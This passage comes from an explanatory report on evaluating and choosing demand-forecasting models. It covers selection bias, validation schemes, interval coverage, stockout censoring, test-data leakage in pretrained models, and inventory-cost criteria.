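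For a single product with a dozen test months, the set will usually contain nearly every candidate. Averaging the errors of similar products in each month gives a more useful answer, but the set then contains the models that could have the lowest average error, so in the 20-product example it would probably keep A despite its two failures. A company that fears failures can replace the average error with another loss, such as the share of products each quarter on which a model did worse than the baseline. The procedure works with any loss if the differences between the models' losses behave the same way throughout the test period. Demand can change during that period, as long as the change affects all the models similarly.

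### Can current conditions predict the better model?

Two models with the same average error can still suit different conditions. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, therefore test whether information available today predicts which model will do better next time. Let $\Delta_{t+1}$ be model A's error minus model B's in the next period, and let $h_t$ be a list of things the company already knows, such as whether it has planned a promotion. The test uses the regression

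$$\Delta_{t+1} = \phi' h_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

If $h_t$ contains only a constant, this reduces to the Diebold–Mariano test, as the review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) points out. For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic can be $nR^2$, where $n$ is the number of test periods and $R^2$ is the share of the sum of squared differences that the regression explains. The tester compares it with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of elements in $h_t$.

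Suppose A's error is 0.05 lower than B's in ordinary months and 0.20 higher in months with a promotion, and one month in five has a promotion. The average difference is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, so a Diebold–Mariano test would show no difference between the models. If the differences vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, a regression on a constant and the promotion plan has an $R^2$ of 0.2. With 60 test months, the statistic is 60 × 0.2 = 12 and the p-value is 0.002, but with 12 months the same pattern gives a statistic of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.30.

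When the test finds a pattern, Giacomini and White suggest using the regression to choose the model for the next period. In the example, the company would use A in ordinary months and B during promotions, and its average error would be 0.04 lower than with either model alone. They also recommend counting how often this rule would have chosen each model during the test period. If it would have chosen the same model 98% of the time, there is little reason to run both.

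The test can find patterns only in the information that the company includes in $h_t$, and every irrelevant item makes a real pattern harder to detect. For retail, natural candidates are promotions, the season and the difference between the models' recent errors. Giacomini and White's test also evaluates the whole forecasting method, including how much history it uses. A complex model that describes demand correctly can forecast worse than a simpler one if the company has too little data to estimate it well. To preserve this effect, the test requires models fitted to a history of limited length, which rules out the growing history that many retailers use.

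Zhu and Timmermann raise a more basic objection. The test starts from the assumption that nothing known today predicts which model will do better. For squared errors, the difference between the two models is

$$(y-f_1)^2-(y-f_2)^2 = (f_2-f_1)(2y-f_1-f_2)$$

Its expected value is zero only if expected demand is exactly halfway between the two forecasts. If the models forecast 90 and 110, expected demand must be 100. If they forecast 95 and 111 next month, it must be 103. Customers don't know the company's forecasts, so nothing makes expected demand follow their midpoint. The assumption is therefore almost certainly false, and we learn little by rejecting it.

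The regression can still be useful for choosing a model despite this objection. The company should judge the resulting rule as it would any other selection rule, by whether it lowers the error in later months. *Predicting Relative Forecasting Performance* (Granziera and Sekhposyan, 2018) found that business indicators, financial conditions and past relative performance generally help to explain which model better forecasts American industrial production and inflation. Both are long national series, so the finding is weak evidence for products with two or three years of history.

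### Why the winner's score is too good

All these measures look better than they should when a company calculates them for a model it chose on the same data. The lowest validation score is partly luck, just as the hindsight best is. If $m_1, \dots, m_M$ are the measured errors of $M$ models, then

$$\mathrm{E}[\min(m_1,\dots,m_M)] \le \min(\mathrm{E}[m_1],\dots,\mathrm{E}[m_M])$$

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) gives a short proof that the lowest of several models' error scores tends to be too low, even when each score is right on average.

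The next table shows how far the lowest score lies below its true value, on average, if the models are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. Its figures are derived from values calculated in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026).

| Models tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
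|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors below the truth | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

If ten models all have a true ratio to the baseline of 0.90, and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the winner's score will be about 0.82 on average. The company would expect an 18% improvement on the baseline and get 10%. Viakhirev and colleagues also proved that, even when the noise is not normal, the bias cannot exceed 2.1 standard errors for ten independent and equally noisy scores.

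The same problem affects the share of products on which a model fails. If ten models each fail on 10% of all products, and the company tests them on only 20 products, some may show no failures by luck. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is 73%, so a company that looks for a model without failures will often find one that was only lucky.

The bias also makes it unfair to compare two types of model when one has had more tuning. In an example from *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018), the best version of method A has a validation error of 0.10 and the best version of method B has 0.06, but B may still be worse on new data. Suppose the company tried two versions of A and 50 of B, all versions of a method are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 0.03. Adding back the expected luck from the table gives about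 0.12 for A and 0.13 for B.

In practice, companies test all their models on the same products and months, so the errors in the models' scores tend to move together and the bias is smaller than in the table. If the errors in any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the bias with ten models falls from 1.54 to 0.69 standard errors.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect on language models and classifiers rather than forecasts. In one experiment, they used 64 test questions to choose among eight setups of a language model. When each setup answered a different eight questions, the winner's score was 18.9 percentage points too high. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, it was 3.1 points too high. Part of this improvement came from each setup answering eight times as many questions. Across all their experiments, sharing questions reduced the bias by a median factor of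 4.9.

A choice can be good even when the winner's score is too good. If ten models are equally good, the winner's score is biased by 1.54 standard errors, but the regret is zero. In the same experiment with shared questions, the chosen setup was only 0.4 points worse than the best. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) also makes this distinction. Scores that are all biased can still identify the best model, while noisy scores can lead to a poor choice. A company can therefore often trust its ranking more than the accuracy it expects from the winner.

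Even an accurate and stable model can produce such false expectations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model's error shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, and the model hardly changes from one sample to the next. The estimated benefit of the decision based on the model nevertheless stays too high.

### Fresh test data and nested validation

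The simplest correction is to score the winner on months that were not used to choose it. In the example with ten equal models, the winner's average score would return to 0.90, as long as demand behaves as before. The company can use these months only once, because if it dislikes the result and switches to the runner-up, it has used them to choose a model. Setting aside the last six of 36 months also leaves only 30 for making the choice.

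Nested validation uses the history more fully by repeating the whole selection at several past dates. For a product group with 36 months of data and a horizon of three months, it could work like this:

1. Hide everything after month 24. Run a rolling-origin test of all ten models on months 1 to 24, and choose the winner.
2. Refit the winner on months 1 to 24, forecast months 25 to 27 and record its errors.
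3. Repeat both steps from months 27, 30 and 33, choosing a winner again each time.
4. Average the errors over the four periods.

The result estimates the accuracy of the selection process rather than of one model, because the process may select a different model at each date. A company that plans to choose again every quarter usually needs this estimate. However, this method takes more computing time. If each inner test uses four dates, the company has to fit 160 models for the selection, compared with 40 in an ordinary test with four dates.

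Some corrections take less computation because they reuse errors the company already has. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions* describes one that requires no new models to be trained. The company draws test periods at random, allowing repeats, finds the model with the lowest error on those periods, and scores it on the periods not drawn. It averages the scores over many draws. For monthly forecasts, it should draw blocks of months, for the same reason as before.

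*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) estimates the bias from the separate parts, or folds, of the test data. For each fold, the company subtracts the lowest error of any model from the overall winner's error. It then adds the average of these gaps to the winner's score. According to *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection*, the correction removed the bias in its developers' simulations but sometimes overcorrected, making the winner look worse than it was.

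### Testing on products the model has never seen

A rolling-origin test measures how well a global model forecasts later months of the products it was trained on. Retailers also launch new products, and a model can forecast those badly even if it does well on the others. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) compares two ways of testing a global model. Time-wise validation trains the model on the early part of every series and tests it on the later part, while series-wise validation trains it on the early part of some series and tests it on the later part of others.

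The researchers used ten neural models and 11 data sets with 5,776 series, including tourism, hospital, traffic and electricity data. For all the methods, they chose the models' settings by nested validation. In the main experiment, they hid 30% of the series until the final test, to imitate new products. In a second experiment, they hid none. They ran both experiments three times with different random choices.

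Three figures were calculated for each validation method. The over-optimism rate is how often a model's final error was higher than the estimate. Selection accuracy is how often the method picked the best of the ten models. The third figure, regret, was measured in MASE.

| Validation method | Over-optimism, 30% new series | Accuracy | Regret | Over-optimism, no new series | Accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
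| Time-wise | 32% | 27% | 0.034 | 31% | 33% | 0.012 |
| Series-wise, one split | 37% | 36% | 0.019 | 42% | 27% | 0.024 |
| Series-wise, five random splits | 26% | 21% | 0.020 | 26% | 36% | 0.020 |
| Series-wise, five folds | 26% | 24% | 0.044 | 26% | 27% | 0.022 |
| Series-wise, five small samples | 27% | 30% | 0.016 | 25% | 27% | 0.020 |

The last method trains on half of the series each time and tests on another 20%.

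When the final test included new series, most series-wise methods had lower regret than time-wise validation. The models they chose also forecast better, with an average MASE of 0.857 to 0.877, compared with 0.883 for those chosen by time-wise validation. Without new series, time-wise validation had the lowest regret. Its chosen models had an average MASE of 0.849, compared with 0.859 to 0.871 for the series-wise methods, including two not shown in the table.

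Time-wise estimates were closest to the final error in both experiments, but they led to worse choices when there were new series. An earlier study by Cerqueira and colleagues illustrates how this can happen. A method can estimate every model's error closely and still put two models in the wrong order, while a method with less accurate estimates ranks them all correctly.

The over-optimism rates are all below 50%, the rate we would expect if estimates were as likely to be too low as too high, so each method's estimates were cautious more often than not. But these rates cover all ten models. The rate for winners is probably higher, because a model is more likely to win when its estimate happens to be too optimistic.

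The averages also make the advantage of series-wise validation look more certain than it is. Each selection accuracy comes from 33 choices, so the difference between 27% and 36% is only three choices. Time-wise validation picked the best model in 18% of cases in two of the runs and in 45% in the third. Most of its disadvantage in MASE comes from one data set of 21 weather series. Without that data set, its gap to the single series-wise split shrinks from 0.025 to 0.008.

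None of the 11 data sets comes from a retailer, and in both experiments the final test covered later months of every series. For products it already sells, a company should test the models on later months. To estimate the probability of failure for its next launch, it should use products the model did not see in training, and give the model only as many months of their history as the new product will have.

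## Why might the estimated risk be too low?

A risk estimate based on errors in a past test period applies to next year only if demand, sales records and the product range stay much the same. Bootstrapping past months does not remove this limitation. Testing the chosen model on months not used to select it does not remove it either, because that corrects only the underestimate of error that comes from picking the model with the lowest score.

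### Lasting changes in demand

Suppose a product sells about 100 units a month, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 20. One model uses the average of the last 24 months as its forecast, and another uses the average of the last three. While demand is stable, their typical errors are 20.4 and 23.1 units, so the long average does better in a test. Then a competitor opens nearby and demand falls permanently to 60. Three months later, the long average is still at 95, and its typical error is 40.5 units. The short average now uses only months since the drop, so its typical error is 23.1 again.

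If each product goes through such a change once every four years on average, a 12-month test will contain no change for 78% of products. A test on thousands of products still captures the risk because the other 22% do change, but only if the changes are independent. A recession or a pandemic changes demand for many products at once, and the company can't estimate that risk from a test period without one.

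Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *TS-Fault* whether a model's accuracy on clean data predicts its accuracy on faulty data. They had 21 models forecast 96 time steps from a history of 336, then damaged the history and repeated the forecasts. They placed each fault where it should affect the forecast most, such as near a turning point, and used five levels of severity. The first two faults in the table affect only the measurements, while the other two imitate changes in the underlying process.

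| Fault in the history | Rank correlation with clean data | Median rise in squared error | Cases with at least ten times the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief spike or shift in one series, recorded at the wrong time | 0.925 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Shock to related series, with the wrong timing or strength in some | 0.952 | 0.1% | 0% |
| New trend, seasonality and volatility, with data missing around the change | 0.032 | 18,000% | 86% |
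| Faulty sensor whose errors spread to related series | 0.055 | 1,400% | 56% |

The models' ranking on clean data was similar to their ranking under measurement faults but had almost no correlation with their ranking under process faults. The first two rankings were similar partly because measurement faults raised no model's median error by more than 18%, so the order was unlikely to change much. The near-zero correlations under process faults are imprecise, because with only 21 models a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce them.

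The pretrained model TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, 0.52, but its error averaged 163 across all the faults. The error of LSTM, an older type of neural network, rose only from 0.73 to 0.78. Zhao and colleagues report that models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.54. But they measure robustness by the percentage rise in error, which makes accurate models look less robust because the same absolute rise is a larger percentage of a small error.

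### What artificial faults can say about real demand

*TS-Fault* alters only the history and scores forecasts against the original future values. In the example above, a model that sees sales fall to 60 and forecasts 60 would be judged against 100, so a model that ignored the fall would score better. This is the right comparison if the fall was a recording error, but it favors the wrong model if a competitor has taken the customers.

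LSTM may look robust partly because it reacts little to recent history. The error of the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, rose from 1.2 to 130, but this forecast is often sensible after a real and lasting change.

The six data sets in *TS-Fault* cover electricity and weather, not product demand, with readings taken at least once an hour. *TS-Fault* bases its faults on documented failures but constructs them artificially, and even the mildest level raised the naive forecast's average squared error about tenfold. The paper is good evidence that a ranking on clean data may not hold when records are badly corrupted, but weak evidence about which model performs best when demand really changes.

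A company can simulate both a recording error and a lasting change on its own products. It can simulate a recording error by halving the last two months of each product's demand history and leaving later demand unchanged. For a lasting change, it halves later demand as well. If some products have already gone through a large change, the forecast errors in the months just after it are better evidence than either simulation.

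### Intervals that cover too little

Many systems give a prediction interval with each forecast, a range that should contain actual demand with a stated probability. Split conformal prediction builds this interval from past errors in three steps.

1. Fit the model to one part of the data and record its absolute errors on $n$ cases from another part.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the stated probability and the brackets mean rounding up.
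3. Subtract this error from each new forecast to get the lower limit, and add it to get the upper limit.

With 19 past errors and a 90% interval, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 units and the new forecast is 50, the interval runs from 38 to 62. The method works because the new error is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions among the 19 old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th.

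That argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning any order of them is equally likely. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, lists this as the condition for the guarantee. A lasting change in demand violates this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, as *PRecover 1.0* (2026) points out. If intervals cover 99% of cases on four fifths of the products and 79% on the rest, overall coverage is still 95%.

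Islam and Mohammed checked how often the actual value fell inside the intervals that their company's system produces for each customer, and repeated the check with a simple method on M5. The table shows the results.

| Demand class | Company, 80% interval | Company, 95% interval | M5, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 81.5% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Erratic | 79.6% | 88.4% | – |
| Intermittent | 71.4% | 74.1% | 79% |
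| Lumpy | 71.0% | 74.2% | 68% |

For the company's lumpy and intermittent customers, spending fell outside the 95% interval about one time in four instead of one in twenty. The overall coverage of 86% hides much of this problem.

Conformal intervals should work for any distribution of errors if the errors are exchangeable and there are enough of them, so spiky demand, which Islam and Mohammed blame, should not by itself cause the failure. The system uses only the customer's own earlier test dates, at most seven. If the errors from one date tend to be large or small together, seven dates provide little more information than seven errors, and the largest of seven covers the next one only 88% of the time. Short histories would affect all four classes, so the larger failure on lumpy and intermittent customers suggests that their errors also change more over time, or that they have even less history.

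Recalculating the intervals as new errors arrive may help. *pyconformal* (2026) describes doing this at every forecast date, separately for each number of steps ahead. The intervals reached their stated 90% coverage on US births, a river's flow and electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, but each of these series has thousands of observations. *CONTINA* (2025), a paper on traffic demand, describes methods that adjust the intervals' width according to how they have performed so far. A monthly product history provides few errors for either approach to use.

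A team can count how often later demand fell inside the interval in each demand class. If this happened too rarely in one class, the team can pool the scaled errors of all the products in that class to build new intervals, then check them on months it did not use to build them.

### Accurate forecasts with poor intervals

A company that uses intervals also has to ask whether the model with the best point forecasts produces the best ones. Islam and Mohammed compared intervals by a score that adds a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and actual demand $y$, it is

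$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The interval score was scaled so that large and small customers were comparable. For a 95% interval, the penalty factor $2/\alpha$ is 40, so missing by one unit raises the score as much as making the interval 40 units wider. Every method's intervals were built in the same way from its own past errors, so the differences in score came from the point forecasts.

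Across the 25 methods, the rankings by point accuracy and by interval score had a correlation of only 0.39. The correlation was 0.61 for smooth customers and 0.02 for intermittent ones. The method with the best point forecasts ranked eleventh for intervals, and some methods moved by 16 places between the two rankings.

On M5, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.89 across seven simple methods. Islam and Mohammed suspected that mixing different families of methods had made the company's rankings disagree. They tested this by adding five pretrained models to the M5 comparison, but the correlation stayed at 0.89. The cause is still unknown, so a team that uses intervals should rank its own candidates both ways.

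### Sales that stop when the shelf is empty

Most companies test forecasts against sales, which cannot exceed the stock available. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) gives the example of a product that sells four units. Demand was four if some stock remained, but at least four if the product sold out. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out that the stock limit cuts off high demand in particular, so the missing sales are not random.

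Suppose a shop starts each day with ten units, and customers want either 8 or 16 with equal probability. The records show sales of 8 or 10. A model that always forecasts 9 has an MAE of 1 against these records, while a model that forecasts the true mean of 12 has an MAE of 3. Against actual demand, both have an MAE of 4, and the forecast of 12 has the lower mean squared error (16 against 25). Testing against sales records therefore understates the first model's error by a factor of four and leads the shop to choose a model whose forecasts reflect its stock limit. If the shop then orders less, future sales will be even lower.

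*FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured stockouts of 863 perishable products in 898 stores of a Chinese online grocer, using three months of hourly sales and stock records. Usually, less than 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but up to 26% were by 8 p.m. Forecasts based on raw sales were 7.37% too low. Estimating the lost sales first removed nearly all of this bias and improved accuracy by 2.73%. Nobody can observe demand after a product sells out, so the researchers tested their estimates by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock.

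M5 and the Favorita grocery data do not record stockouts, so a zero may mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shop had none to sell. Results on these datasets therefore measure how well models forecast sales, and nobody knows how much higher the errors against demand would be. The planning system in *Phorecaster365* (2026), designed for pharmaceutical sales, avoids this confusion by labelling true zeros, closed outlets, incomplete data and stockouts separately.

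Excluding sold-out days from the test does not solve the problem. In the example, only the days with demand of 8 would remain, and the forecast of 9 would look even better compared with the forecast of 12. A team can instead calculate the share of sold-out periods for each product and check whether the model ranking is the same on products that rarely sell out. It can also count how often the forecast was below sales on sold-out days, because those forecasts were certainly too low, even if the size of the error is unknown.

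### Promotions and launches missing from the test

Wang and colleagues found that promotions raised sales by a median factor of 1.43, and by a factor of more than 2.06 in a quarter of cases. A model can forecast ordinary months well and still miss increases of this size. Suppose its error is 0.8 times the baseline's in ordinary months and 1.5 times the baseline's in months with a promotion. In a test year with no promotions, the average ratio of its error to the baseline's is 0.80. If the company runs promotions in three months of the next year, that average will rise to 0.98, and the model will have lost almost all of its advantage.

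Even a test that includes promotions can make them look easier to forecast than they are. Wang and colleagues found more stockouts when discounts were deeper, so sales records may understate demand most during the largest promotions.

If the test period has a different mix of ordinary months, promotions and seasonal peaks than next year will, a team can calculate the error for each separately and weight it by its share of next year's calendar. This doesn't work for a type of event that is missing from the test period. In that case, the team needs to test on an older period that includes one, or treat the risk as unknown. Product launches have the same problem, and estimating their error requires a test on products that the model did not see in training.

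### Products missing from the test

Products with short histories often drop out before anyone calculates an error. In Islam and Mohammed's test, this left only 1,887 of the 5,779 customers. Suppose a model failed on 10% of those 1,887. If the company then used it for all 5,779, it could fail on anywhere from 3% to 71% of them, depending on how it did on the customers left out. A confidence interval calculated from the 1,887 would not reflect this uncertainty.

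A test built from today's catalogue also omits every product that the company has dropped. Demand for many of these products was probably falling, so the test misses forecasts that stayed too high as sales declined.

The team can fix this by listing every product in the catalogue as it stood on each test date and recording which ones it scored, which it left out and why, and each group's share of sales. If the company uses a simple fallback forecast for products without enough history, the team should score that forecast too, because planners will act on it.

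### Test data that a pretrained model has already seen

The estimated risk of a pretrained model may also be too low because the model may have been trained on the data used to test it. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 such models. Of the 401 data sets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any model.

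Indirect leakage occurs when the training data include related series from the same months as the test. In one experiment, a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without being trained on metro data. Training it on data from other transport in the city during the test months cut its error by 43%. In another experiment, a small model forecast an American stock index during the crash of early 2020. Its average error up to the start of May was 12% lower when its training data included other stock indices from that year, although these made up only seven of the 484 training series. A model trained on other retailers' sales from the test months could gain a similar advantage if a shared shock affected demand in those months.

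*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented training data of six pretrained models with common benchmarks. Five had been trained on M5 data and four on Favorita sales, the two main public sources of retail data. This shows that developers used these data sets, but not that they used the parts that others use to test the models.

The researchers also developed a way to detect leakage without access to the training data. They briefly trained each model further on a data set and measured how fast its error fell and how far its parameters moved. A model already trained on the data should improve quickly with little movement. Averaged across the data sets a model had been trained on and those it had not, the method was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a company cannot rely on it to rule out leakage.

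Leakage does not necessarily make a large difference. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured its effect in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They tested four versions of Chronos, whose training data include daily rainfall from some American weather stations but not from others nearby. They compared the models' accuracy on 299 stretches of rainfall from the first group of stations and 300 from the second, all from the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the first group. So did five other models whose published training data include neither group, which suggests that the first group is harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they concluded with 97.5% confidence that any advantage from training on the data was below about 5% to 6%.

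That figure refers to the loss that Chronos minimises in training. MASE was not useful here because 73% of days were dry, so every model forecast zero most of the time. The study would have reliably detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The upper limit is below 11.5% because the observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would cause.

A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models and continued training. Five of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a record before they forecast it noticeably better, and the sixth, a version of Moirai, showed no effect after 320. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's normal training included each day of the original rainfall records about once. TimesFM also improved on records that were in its training data only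 as near-copies or blended with others, so indirect leakage may affect it more.

Rainfall at individual stations is a poor guide to product sales, and other evidence suggests that leakage does improve scores. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which Moirai's scores got worse on most of the affected data sets after researchers retrained it without data related to the benchmark. Meyer and colleagues mention documented cases in which leakage improved scores by more than 50%. The size of leakage's effect on M5 is still unknown.

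Testing on a company's private sales data rules out direct leakage but not indirect leakage, because public training data from the same months may contain the same shocks. Meyer and colleagues recommend using only test data recorded after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. But those newer months can be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons. Rainfall from mid-2024 onwards was easier for Chronos to forecast than earlier rainfall, and the gap was about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure. A team should therefore calculate the pretrained model's lead over a local method, such as exponential smoothing, both before and after the cutoff. If the lead is much smaller afterwards, the later figure is the safer estimate, although a few months of data may not be enough to tell leakage from chance.

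## How should stock costs and risk decide the final choice?

A forecast error costs money when it leads to the wrong amount of stock, and being short rarely costs the same as having too much. Suppose a shop loses $9 for every unit it is short and $1 for every unit left over, and orders exactly what its model forecasts. A forecast 10 units too low costs $90, while one 10 units too high costs $10. Two models with the same MAE can therefore differ in cost by a factor of nine.

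### The newsvendor rule

The newsvendor rule gives the cheapest stock level for a single selling period. Its name comes from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let $u$ be the cost of being one unit short and $o$ the cost of one surplus unit. If the shop already plans to stock $q$ units, one more unit saves $u$ when demand $D$ exceeds $q$ and costs $o$ when it does not. The shop should keep adding units until the two expected amounts balance, which happens when

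$$P(D \le q) = \frac{u}{u+o}$$

With $u = 9$ and $o = 1$, the shop should stock the 90% quantile of demand, the level that demand exceeds only one time in ten. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that is 126 units, and the expected cost is $35. Stocking the mean would cost $80. If the shop already stocked the 90% quantile, a model that cut the standard deviation of the forecast error by 10% would save only $3.50 more. A company that orders the amount its point forecast predicts may therefore save more by changing how much it orders than by changing its model.

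The company can get the quantile from a model that forecasts the whole range of demand, or from past errors. To use past errors, it subtracts past forecasts from actual demand, takes the 90% quantile of the differences and adds it to the new forecast. This also corrects a steady bias, because if a model always forecasts 10 units too low, its safety stock rises by 10 units. The company should therefore compare the models' costs after adding each model's own safety stock.

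The rule covers one period, after which unsold stock is worthless. *Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) describes a clothing manufacturer that could not use the rule for this reason. Companies that carry stock over often use an order-up-to policy instead. At each review, they order enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a target $S$. Chin and colleagues use

$$S = \mu(L+R) + z\,\sigma\sqrt{L+R}$$

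where $\mu$ is the forecast per month, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $L$ is the delivery time, $R$ is the time between reviews, and $z$ is the standard normal quantile for the target. With a forecast of 10 a month, a standard deviation of 4, six months' delivery, monthly reviews and a 90% target, $S$ is 84 units. The square root assumes that errors in different months are independent. If they all went the same way, the target would have to be 106.

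The newsvendor ratio can still guide the target, with $o$ as the cost of holding a unit for one period. The VN2 competition, which scored entrants on stock costs over several weeks of ordering, charged 1.0 for each lost sale and 0.2 for each unit held at the end of a week, a ratio of 83%. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used one global model of gradient-boosted trees to forecast all 599 product-and-store series, then an ordering rule that weighed the two costs. The win supports using one good model with a cost-aware rule, although the total cost does not show how much each contributed.

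### Where better accuracy lowered cost

Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared seven models on one food department from the Californian stores in M5. Over 28 test days, they set each day's order equal to the forecast and charged 1 for each surplus unit and 2, 5 or 10 for each unit short. The table shows four of the models. The average shortage and surplus can be calculated from the reported MAE and costs.

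| Model | MAE | Average shortage | Average surplus | Cost, $u=2$ | Cost, $u=5$ | Cost, $u=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.505 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 4.52 | 8.29 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.293 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.93 | 3.85 | 7.05 |
| LSTM | 1.243 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.86 | 3.70 | 6.78 |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.89 | 3.67 | 6.65 |

All three trained models were more accurate than the naive forecast and led to lower costs at every shortage cost $u$. Among the three, accuracy predicted cost less well. The trees and the temporal CNN, a neural network that scans the history with filters, had the same MAE, but the trees cost 5% more at $u = 5$ because their orders fell short more often or by more. The LSTM was the most accurate, but it was no longer the cheapest once shortages became expensive. This last result might change under a sensible ordering rule, because at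 $u = 10$ the shop should stock the 91% quantile, yet even the temporal CNN's orders met only 63% of demand.

An earlier study, *The inventory performance of forecasting methods* (Petropoulos, Wang and Disney, 2019), simulated a more realistic ordering policy, called order-up-to, on 334 monthly industry series from the M3 competition. Delivery times ran up to 12 months, and the service targets were 90%, 95% and 99%. The study scored 11 methods on a mix of holding cost, service level and how much orders swung from month to month. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by MASE, and the three least accurate methods were also the three worst for stock.

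The order in the middle of the table changed between accuracy and stock performance. Automatically selected exponential smoothing ranked third on accuracy and seventh on stock performance, while automatically selected ARIMA ranked sixth and eighth. The average of their forecasts ranked first on accuracy and third on stock performance. Many of these series describe whole industries, so the link between accuracy and stock performance could be weaker for single products.

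### Where it did not

Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, found almost no link between forecast accuracy and inventory performance in simulated demand for truck parts. They created 48 scenarios by varying the number of trucks, how long parts last and whether the fleet grows. They trained seven methods on two years of daily demand and used them to forecast the third year. A second simulator then added up the costs of holding stock, ordering, rush deliveries, transport and poor service.

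| Method | MAE | Total cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.43 | 750 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 820 |
| SVR | 0.50 | 840 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 780 |
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 740 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 750 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 780 |

Random forest and XGBoost, both built from decision trees, had the same MAE but differed in cost by 9%. Croston's method was cheapest despite an MAE about a fifth higher. Within a scenario, the correlation between MAE and cost averaged −0.16, so MAE was almost useless for predicting cost. One likely reason is that the researchers tuned every method to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts when most days have no demand. The simulation also gave all parts the same price and delivery time, and its safety-stock formula assumed normally distributed demand, which is a poor fit for parts that have no demand on most days. Croston's method cost only about 1% less than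 random forest, too small a difference to recommend it on this evidence.

Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real spare-parts orders with each of their 38 methods and counted the orders that the warehouse could fill completely. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders completely, with a correlation of −0.555 between the two rankings (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26). Methods that forecast demand for months that had none left more stock on the shelf, which let the warehouse fill more orders.

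That result measures service but leaves out the cost of the extra stock. All the methods used the same safety factor $z$, so a method that forecasts too high will tend to give better service. A company might get the same service from a more accurate model by raising $z$. It would be fairer to compare how much money each model needs in stock to reach the required service.

The contract also explains why shortages mattered so much. If an order contains five parts and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, the warehouse can fill only 77% of such orders. To fill 80%, it needs each part available 95.6% of the time. A shortage cost estimated for one part alone would be too low.

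*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) simulated order-up-to policies on M5 data and found that accuracy matters more when holding a unit costs about as much as losing a sale, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best one for managing stock, especially with short delivery times, frequent reviews and intermittent demand.

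### Choosing for accuracy and cost together

A company can include stock costs when it chooses or tunes its forecasts. In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) did this for 229 products of a British manufacturer. They set the smoothing parameter by simulating orders and comparing the service achieved with the target, instead of minimising squared error. Stock performance improved, although the forecasts became less accurate.

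Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) combined four models that forecast the whole range of possible demand in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*. They chose the weights for accuracy, for cost, or for both. To balance both, an algorithm searched for sets of weights that no other set beat on both criteria, then picked the set whose accuracy and cost were closest to the best value of each. They tested the combinations on M5 and on spare parts from the Royal Air Force, with a holding cost of 1 and three shortage costs. The table shows average cost.

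| Forecast | M5, $u=4$ | M5, $u=9$ | M5, $u=19$ | Parts, $u=4$ | Parts, $u=9$ | Parts, $u=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model alone | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 135.1 |
| Equal weights | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
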